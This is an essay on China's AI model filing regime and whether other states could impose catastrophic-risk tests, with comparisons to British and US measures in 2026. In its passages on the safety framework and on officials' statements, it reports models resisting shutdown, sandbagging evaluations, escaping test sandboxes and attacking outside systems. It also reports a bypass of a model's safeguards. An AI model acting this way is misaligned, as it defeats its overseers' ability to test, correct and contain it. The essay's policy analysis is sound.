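Kimi K3 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2 and well behind the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It could not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. In "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

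The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if directed to and given a way in. But the simulated network has no defenders, and its builders made sure that a path through it existed. The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.2, on longer chains of attack. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often completed the early stages but solved none of the challenges. These models are dangerous enough to need testing, but the results don't show that any of them could cause a catastrophe.

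The gap is also narrowing. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

None of this directly measures the service Chinese users see. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, and UK AISI did not use the developers' services for the open models either. Z.ai can add filters to its own chatbot that neither institute would have encountered. When CAISI compared refusals, it used the public versions of the American models with their filters on. The comparison is therefore not a fair measure of Z.ai's chatbot, but it is a fair measure of the weights Z.ai released, which anyone can download and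 run without filters.

Refusal can be the worse outcome in cybersecurity, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers and a model that refuses all such work can't help them. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, because criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

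### Political filtering and other safeguards

Chinese companies have spent more than three years teaching models to refuse political questions. This work might help them address weapons risks, since they could use the same training methods, test banks and moderation staff. It might also take up the time of people who would otherwise work on those risks.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that fit the second possibility slightly better. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment, while DeepSeek received a D- and an F. But a company that publishes almost nothing will probably get a bad grade for risk assessment whatever it does in private, and the grades for current harms are also low.

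GLM-5.2's refusals offer a little support for the first possibility. Most of the 30 malicious requests it refused had no obvious connection to Chinese politics, so Z.ai had evidently trained it to refuse more than the standard's political prompts. It is impossible to tell from the result whether Z.ai's experience with political refusals made that training easier, or whether it would have done the same without any filing rule.

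In 2025, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and found problems with both censorship and security. Results from a single developer can't show that one causes the other. A larger comparison of Chinese and American models would not show it either, because their developers also differ in computing power, how often they release weights and how long they have had safety teams. Researchers also can't compare Chinese chatbots with and without political filtering, because practically every public chatbot in China has to follow the same content rules.

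Differences among Chinese developers at least suggest that the filing rule doesn't determine how risky a model becomes. In Concordia AI's first report, the risk indices of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Over the same year and under the same rule, the biology risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. Loss-of-control risk also rose sharply for Grok, whose American developer, xAI, didn't have to satisfy the CAC.

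The answer may also depend on the test. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma et al., 2026) compared Chinese and American models and found that safety varied with the language, the type of input and the kind of test. A model could look well protected on typed English questions and much less so on questions in another language or with a picture.

Researchers could test whether political refusals spread to other subjects by taking two copies of an open-weight model, training only one to refuse the standard's political prompts, and giving both the same biology and cyber tests. They would not need the CAC's permission or a company's private data. The experiment would not show whether filing takes staff away from other kinds of safety work.

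## Steps by Chinese regulators towards catastrophic risk

By late 2026 Chinese officials were warning publicly about loss of control over AI, and TC260 had described the risk in three editions of its AI Safety Governance Framework. But no binding rule in force appears to require companies to test models for catastrophic risk before release. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng sorted Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The steps since then can be sorted in much the same way.

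| Legal force | Step | What it does about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Xi Jinping on loss of control, July 2026; a CAC official on the same subject, September 2026 | Signals priorities to officials and companies |
| Voluntary document | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, 2025 and 2026; emergency-response guide, 2025 | Describes risks and recommends precautions |
| Government policy | Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Tells developers to improve their ability to detect and stop improper behaviour |
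| Mandatory standard | Standard for the safety of AI agents | Nothing yet, because it is still a draft |
| Statute | AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | Gives later rules a legal basis, without detailed duties |
| Binding rule | Rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026 | Nothing directly, because they address emotional dependence |

### Three editions of the Framework

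TC260 has published an edition of the Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It worked on the third edition, released on 14 September 2026, with companies, research institutes and the CAC's data and technology support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
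| Weapons and attacks | AI could give malicious actors knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons | Extremists could use a model's knowledge to make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or missiles | A section on cyberattacks includes attacks that AI agents start on their own |
| Loss of control | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | The same danger could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. Preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Models have reportedly resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers and broken out of test environments |
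| Open models | Flaws in a foundation model can spread to products built on it | Criminals could train "malicious models" more easily | Users can remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |

The entry on weapons in edition 1.0 is based on Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The entries on loss of control in the first two editions are based on a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

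TC260's warnings about loss of control have become much more concrete. In 2024 it wrote only that it could not rule out a struggle with AI for control. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reported incidents in which some models rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down, while others performed worse on purpose once they noticed they were being tested, or broke into outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can foresee or control. China's own developers have reason to take this seriously, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the UK AI Security Institute's test sandbox in August 2026, according to Reuters.

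TC260's view of open models has also developed. In the Carnegie Endowment article *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) considered version 2.0's warning about malicious models a significant development, but called the proposed remedy "unsatisfying" because it amounted to assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. Version 3.0 identifies the harder problem of copies beyond the developer's control. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards.

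None of this binds a company. In Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, calls the Framework a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. He adds that companies may also gain their customers' trust by following it. Unlike the 2025 standard for generative AI, the Framework has no filing procedure to give it force in practice.

TC260's commitment on catastrophic risk is also cautious, and a company could agree with all of it without changing what it does. TC260 says China should actively study common norms for dealing with such risks, and in the same paragraph it calls AI innovation the first priority. It wants regulators to use sandboxes, here meaning supervised trials in which companies may make mistakes with new technology, and it calls for prompt action against threats to human survival.

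The Framework also covers many risks besides catastrophic ones. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, a Korean commentary, finds that 3.0 includes all the disaster risks Americans discuss, along with ideological security, the loss of cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. TC260 lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent risks because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. The commentary concludes that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. This contrast is a little too simple, since 3.0 includes both fears, but it suggests that a test for catastrophic risk would have to compete with many other official concerns.

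### What leaders and officials have said

*AI Safety in China* reported that Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven officials, spoke against unchecked competition in AI in Davos in early 2025. In June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

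In July 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation used in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI should always remain under human control.

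Some of this wording had been in official documents for more than a year. Xi had asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response at the April 2025 Politburo session, and TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle that September. After Xi's July speech, TC260 expanded the principle in version 3.0 with nearly the same list of measures. So the Party's top leadership had adopted the technical experts' language, and the experts could then reuse it with more authority. That makes it safer for a junior official to propose a rule, though it doesn't oblige anyone to write one.

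Analysts disagree about how much such statements show. MIRI, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, presents Xi's remarks as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate with other countries. A speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

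An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) was more sceptical. She said China had used earlier talks with the Biden administration mainly to learn about the United States, and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI. She would judge Beijing's seriousness by whether it sent technical experts to the next talks. This is a reasonable test of diplomacy, but China could regulate its own companies strictly while conceding nothing abroad.

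The CAC's most direct statement came on 1 September 2026 from Wang Lihong, deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that she named five groups of risks, the second of which includes "extreme loss of control" (极端失控). She cited recent incidents in which agents had escaped from sandboxes during safety tests and attacked real systems, and said this risk required high vigilance. She also said advanced models had made network attacks much easier.

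*AI Safety in China* ran the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", but the "AIxBio" part needs some qualification. Wang said that AI lowers the barriers to entering biology and genetics, but the danger she named was research that violates scientific ethics, and she did not mention biological weapons. She placed the remark between harmful online content and lost jobs, not alongside "extreme loss of control". China's earlier arms control white paper, published in late 2025, discussed AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses but did not address AI's role in biological or nuclear weapons, according to *AI Safety in China*.

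In her fifth group, "technological hegemony", Wang accused certain countries of publishing false test reports on large models to discredit other countries' technology. She named no report, but the American government's unflattering assessments of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models are obvious candidates. A regulator who holds this view will not easily accept foreign results as grounds for stopping a Chinese model.

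Beijing also treats preventing loss of control as separate from slowing AI development. When the heads of leading American companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering". The next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To* (2026) reported. These positions are compatible if officials see loss of control as an engineering problem that standards and supervision can solve. Such officials might well accept a test at filing but would probably resist a limit on training.

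### A law, a guide and a policy on agents

The amended Cybersecurity Law puts AI safety into national legislation for the first time. Its new clause commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the clause sets no detailed duties for companies but gives future AI rules a legislative basis. A ministry could later cite it to require tests for dangerous capabilities.

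TC260's voluntary guide of September 2025 on responding to incidents in generative AI services is closer to a company's daily work. *AI Safety in China* found that it mentions frontier risks only briefly, so it does little to fill the gap that James Zhang's group wanted to address with emergency measures for catastrophic AI risk. A plan for quickly taking down illegal chatbot output is less useful for containing an agent that has copied itself onto other people's servers.

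Policy on agents has gone further. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a document that identified "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, they told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also said users should know what an agent decides on its own and should keep the final say. Reuters calls the document both a policy and a set of rules, and reports no penalty and no test that an agent must pass.

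The technical work behind this policy is mostly about ordinary failures. TC260, which recently set up a working group on AI safety, published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says the report concentrates on near-term problems such as leaked data, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against loss of control too.

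An appendix to Framework 3.0 builds on this by advising companies to give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve its riskiest actions, and withdraw its credentials when they retire it. OhmyNews compares this advice to managing staff. China has already issued a guidance document on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026. An agent that has learned to deceive its supervisors might get around some of these controls, but they would make it easier to trace what it had done.

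China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, the step most likely to change what companies must do. Tse believes it would be the world's first. It would have the legal force that the 2025 standard for generative AI formally lacks. If it included a test, with a pass mark, of whether an agent obeys an order to stop, that would be China's first binding test for a form of loss of control. If it mainly covered identities and permissions, it would be little more than good security practice. TC260 left its 2024 sentence on catastrophic risk out of the 2025 standard, so a test of whether agents obey stop orders could also be dropped from the final version.

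### Companion chatbots as a test case

The rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, show that the CAC can extend its procedure to a new harm. A user could become dependent on a chatbot even if each of its answers is acceptable, so testing with the 2025 standard's question banks would not detect the problem.

The CAC's draft of December 2025 would require a company whose chatbot already has a filing number to do another security assessment when it adds a character that acts as a devoted friend. The company would need a further assessment if new technology substantially changed the service, if the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or if it might threaten national security, the public interest or users' rights. The company would send each assessment report to the provincial cyberspace office.

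The assessment in the draft covered how people use the service. Kapok would have to report how many users it had, how old they were and how long they stayed, and explain how it recognised users in danger, when a person took over from the model and how it handled complaints. The final rules ban AI partners for minors, but *AI Safety in China* interprets them as encouraging companion services in principle, within defined limits.

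The companion rules are evidence that states can bind AI firms. The CAC wrote new triggers for a harm that its question banks could not measure, and changed what the company had to examine. It also moved quickly. Framework 2.0 listed emotional dependence as a risk in September 2025, and binding rules were in force ten months later. The Framework had included weapons and loss of control for a year longer, but neither had a comparable rule by December 2026. The Framework may not have caused the companion rules, since the CAC has long been concerned with protecting minors. Still, the timing shows that slow procedure isn't what has held back a rule on catastrophic risk.

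Some of the method would transfer poorly to catastrophic risk. A threshold based on users makes sense for emotional dependence because a service with a million lonely users can do more harm than one with a hundred. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen can be dangerous with only one user, and a model that escapes from a company's test environment has no public users. Kapok can also see dependence developing in its records and intervene, whereas a catastrophe may come without warning.

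The new harm was also convenient for the CAC to regulate. It arose in conversations with the public, especially children, which were already within the agency's mandate. The CAC could assess it with usage records and trained moderators, without a biology laboratory or a simulated network. Few people in government had a strategic reason to object.

### What a catastrophic-risk filing would still need

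A binding requirement would first have to define which models it covers. The current triggers measure a model's audience, by either its capacity to sway opinion or its number of users. The commerce ministry's proposed export rules use computation, parameters and rankings, but they apply only when a technology leaves China. Framework 3.0 suggests grading risk by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale of deployment, and OhmyNews counts five grades. Level of intelligence comes closest to what is needed, but a regulator would still have to turn it into something a company can measure before launch, such as a score on a cyberattack test.

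The timing would also have to change, because the incidents Wang described happened during safety tests, before a filing would have been due. TC260's Framework 3.0 includes safety guidance for research and development, but the guidance is voluntary. A binding version might require Kapok to notify the authorities before it trained a model above the threshold, and to pass a first round of tests before its own engineers ran the model with internet access. Officials would have to visit a laboratory with no product to approve, which would be a much bigger change to the regime than adding questions to a test bank.

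A general AI law could settle both points, but none is close to passing. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but published no official draft, according to The Legal 500. In August 2026, a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on a broader law. Scholars have supplied the detailed ideas, and their drafts were still attracting attention that October.

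The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, a draft led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator, put separate duties on foundation models and require licences for high-risk activities. The *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* covers the development of AI as well as its provision and use, so it could apply to a model before anyone offers it to the public. *AI Safety in China* reported that another expert draft, updated in 2025, added protection for whistleblowers and widened the scope of ethics reviews. Whistleblowers would be especially useful for internal models, which officials and outside testers may not know about. These drafts show that Chinese lawyers have considered most of the missing provisions, but the drafts have no legal force, and an official text could omit any of these provisions.

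### Who could run the tests

The CAC has the strongest claim to run a filing system for catastrophic risk, because it already decides whether a model may launch. But its reviewers are only known to have experience with content and paperwork. Wang's statement suggests that the CAC's cybersecurity bureau follows incidents at foreign laboratories closely. That is some evidence of knowledge, but following an incident in the news takes much less skill than building a test that would have predicted it.

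The industry ministry has a better technical base in CAICT, the think tank whose benchmark now includes loss of control and dangerous misuse. The ministry also helped write the May 2026 policy on agents. However, its main duty is to develop the industry, and technical experts don't necessarily treat these risks as urgent. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank, which *AI Safety in China*'s summary does not name, accepted that artificial general intelligence might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so its staff could at least run relevant tests.

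China's nearest counterpart to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched in France in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its origins among experts. The association gives the government experts to consult but, as of mid-2025, apparently not an independent tester.

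Some of the most relevant public testing comes from outside the government. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Concordia AI's risk-monitoring platform covers 47 models, and the organisation publishes the results in Chinese and English without apparent difficulty. The authorities evidently tolerate a Chinese organisation that reports on the dangers of Chinese models, but that is different from letting its results delay a launch. Reuters reports that China's emerging system relies partly on outside testing, but that Beijing has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

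The most workable arrangement would probably be for the CAC to keep deciding which models can launch and for CAICT or another technical body to test them. Seven agencies signed the Interim Measures, so sharing the work would not be unusual. But the testers would need the model's weights or equivalent access, a budget for long evaluations, and the right to report a failure even when the industry ministry would prefer a launch. No measure adopted so far gives any Chinese body all three.

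## Whether other states could do the same

Five conditions help the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) make companies wait. One of them, party influence inside firms, is found only in China and a few other one-party states. The other four exist to some degree in many countries.

| Condition | Peculiar to China? | Would a catastrophic-risk rule need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of app stores and network access | App stores, no. Blocking foreign services on a large scale, largely | Only for public services. It can't reach internal models or downloaded weights |
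| A large home market | No, but small countries lack one | Yes, to influence foreign developers. Much less for developers based in the country |
| Wide official discretion with little judicial review | Partly | Some discretion, but not weak courts |
| Party influence inside firms | Yes | No, though officials would need another way to learn what happens inside |
| Developers who cannot easily leave | Partly | Yes, if the rule covers training or internal use |

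A few companies control what most people install on their phones, in China and elsewhere. A parliament could require them to check for a filing number, as the deep synthesis rules do. Blocking foreign websites on the Chinese scale takes a filtered national network, which most democracies don't have and would not want to build.

Market size matters most when the developer is foreign. Apple waited partly because about a sixth of its revenue came from China. If a small country demanded months of testing, developers might not release their models there. Its citizens would then go without the product, and the model would be no safer.

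The CAC's wide discretion would be harder to exercise in a country with independent courts. Its repeated tests of large models have no explicit legal basis, and a company there could challenge such demands. But democracies already make companies wait for permission to sell medicines, and those companies can contest a refusal. A regulator for catastrophic risk would need freedom to change its tests as models improved. A statute could grant that freedom while still requiring deadlines and written reasons.

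Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate a Party organisation, but the companies and consultants who describe the filing process don't seem to mention it. The pressure they describe comes from outside the firm. A Party branch might be more useful for learning about models that a company uses only internally. A democracy would need inspectors or protected whistleblowers for that.

A company cannot escape a rule about market access by leaving the country. If Kapok, the hypothetical company in Guangzhou, moved to Singapore, it would still need the CAC's acceptance to serve the mainland public. A limit on training is easier to escape by moving. Beijing has made moving harder, for example by forcing Meta and Manus to undo their deal. A democracy could restrict technology exports but could not easily stop researchers from emigrating. A strict rule on training would probably need an agreement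 among the few countries where companies can train the largest models.

A catastrophic-risk rule would also need a public body able to measure dangerous capabilities, and the United States and Britain are closer to having one than China is.

### The British register

Many governments, including those of France, Germany and the Netherlands, now keep registers of algorithms. Pi and colleagues compared China's with Britain's because both are compulsory and fairly mature but come from very different political systems. Using the official rules, explanatory notes and application forms, they compared the registers' aims, legal basis, coverage, required information, and publication and upkeep. They also counted the published entries, but did not try to measure whether either register works.

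| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Companies that offer algorithmic services to the public | Central government departments and some other public bodies |
| Legal basis | Binding rules from the CAC and other agencies | Government policy, without a statute |
| Check before use | Officials review the submission and can withhold a number | None |
| Consequence of not registering | No lawful launch, removal from app stores, fines | None |
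| What the public sees | A short summary in a downloadable document | Detailed records in a searchable database |
| Updates | Within ten working days of a change | Promptly, but each body decides which changes count |

Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, began as a voluntary pilot in November 2021 and became compulsory for central government in February 2024. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. The register had fewer than ten entries in 2022 and about eighty by 2025, compared with thousands in China.

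One entry, from 2022, is for a tool to help police in Hampshire and the Thames Valley judge the risk of further domestic abuse. In it, the police list the data behind the tool and 46 risk factors, and promise an impact assessment before they start using the tool. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or updated the entry to show that they had put the tool on hold. A Chinese entry would have told the public far less, but the CAC could have refused a company a filing number until the company handed over the missing document.

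Pi and colleagues conclude that a register gives officials real control only if registration is compulsory, someone verifies the entries, and failure has consequences. None of these conditions requires a one-party state. In 2022, a House of Lords committee recommended regular reviews and some form of penalty for Britain's register. Pi and colleagues also describe China's registry as a structure that regulators can extend to new technologies, which supports the idea of adding a catastrophic-risk test.

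Comparing China with Britain can't show whether a democracy could bind AI companies, because Britain's register does not apply to them. The two systems differ in target and purpose as well as politics, so Britain's lack of penalties may only reflect how a government deals with its own departments. The European Union's AI Act will require registration of some high-risk systems, but Pi and colleagues, writing in late 2025, found no register of private-sector AI in Europe.

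### The United States in June and July 2026

The American government provided a closer comparison. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, says in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* that the order prohibits any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two models that Anthropic had already released.

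| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The GPT-5.6 series |
| Government action | Required a licence for access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States | Asked for a limited preview before the public release |
| Authority | Export control law | No legal order that either side has made public |
| Effect | Anthropic switched off both models for all customers | About 20 companies had access at first |
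| Start | 12 June | 26 June |
| End | Commerce eased the requirement on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June | Public release on 9 July |
| Duration | 18 days | 13 days |

Fable 5 was a public model with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some of those safeguards removed for a small group of users. Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the danger, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it shut down the models worldwide within hours.

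According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed this account, saying that the method was narrow and revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

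The legal authority was uncertain too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters usually cover sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this one unprecedented in breadth. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners in general. It also doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein considers the authority at least plausible. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after the first known lawsuit, which left the courts little time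 to decide.

In exchange for the US lifting export controls on its Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), which also cites Reuters.

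The pressure on OpenAI was less formal. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it limited the preview at the government's request and "shared" its partners' participation with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) goes further, saying the government approved the participants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying The Information, quotes a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer.

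The later permission for a public launch is less certain, because the AFP report in Khaleej Times, *OpenAI to launch powerful new GPT-5.6 model publicly on July 9* (2026), attributes it to one unnamed source who spoke to Axios. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* adds that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, first ran more tests, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

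In practice this resembled the Chinese filing. OpenAI had no published legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor. That may not fully explain why it waited. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order.

### What the American cases add

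The party-state argument looks weaker after these events. American officials made two leading developers withdraw or hold back their best models, though the officials had neither obedient courts nor a party organisation inside either company. The officials were worried about what the models could do, particularly in cyberattacks. No public record shows the CAC holding back a model for that reason, so the American cases are better evidence about catastrophic risk than anything in the Chinese filing system.

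The US restrictions are much weaker evidence that a democracy can keep such a requirement in place. They lasted less than three weeks, while Chinese companies have had to file for more than three years. Washington had no published standard for deciding which models were too dangerous. It had also worked with Anthropic on Fable's safeguards before the launch and, according to The Decoder, raised no objection to the planned release. The order was therefore a recall, and it would have come too late if someone had already used the model for a serious attack.

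The order also left gaps. It did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models internally but barred their foreign colleagues, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Tech Policy Press reports that the partial easing on 26 June restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations.

Wide discretion caused similar problems in both countries. Like the company in Hangzhou that failed its first audit, Anthropic complained that officials had not properly explained their decision. Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out because of its dispute with the Pentagon, although the request to OpenAI two weeks later made that less likely. Anthropic could at least object publicly, and Bloomberg published the letter within four days. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models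 through a statutory process with clear rules.

Few other governments could do what Washington did, because few have a leading developer under their jurisdiction. Britain could perhaps have kept Fable 5 from the British public, but it could not have switched the model off everywhere.

### From one state to states in general

For years, China has made large AI companies wait for permission to launch, even though they had good reasons to launch sooner. This one example disproves the claim that no state can do so. But another state can rely on it only if that state has, or can replace, whatever made the requirement work in China. The American cases suggest that a state can enforce a short interruption without weak courts or party influence. Neither China nor any state without those conditions has yet shown that it can enforce a permanent requirement for dangerous capabilities.

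A single case is very weak evidence of how likely other states are to succeed. Even if China had been picked at random from all the states that might try such a rule, its success could not rule out a success rate as low as 5% at the usual 95% level of confidence, because a rate that low would still produce a success one time in twenty. In fact, people discuss China because its rule took effect, and they hear less about governments that considered one and gave up. A better estimate would need a list of the governments that tried, including those that retreated when companies objected. Trump's order of 2 June shows that even a government with the power to require licences may decide against it.

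The Chinese case is also a poor guide to how much such a rule must restrict free speech. The CAC reviews political content through the same procedure that makes companies wait, so nobody can observe the effects of the waiting requirement separately from those of censorship. In principle, a democracy could make companies wait while it tests whether a model can break into a network, without ever asking the model about politics. But officials who can withhold permission for one reason may use that power for another. Altman had a related worry. He wrote on X that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

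American law may also protect what a model writes. The lawsuit of 23 June argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress has exempted from some sanctions powers, as Harvard Law Review notes. A rule with narrow grounds for refusal and a right of appeal would carry less risk of censorship but would also give a company more ways to delay a justified order. How much of that protection a country should give up for safety is a question of values, and China's record is of little help in answering it because the Party regards control over speech as a benefit of the system.
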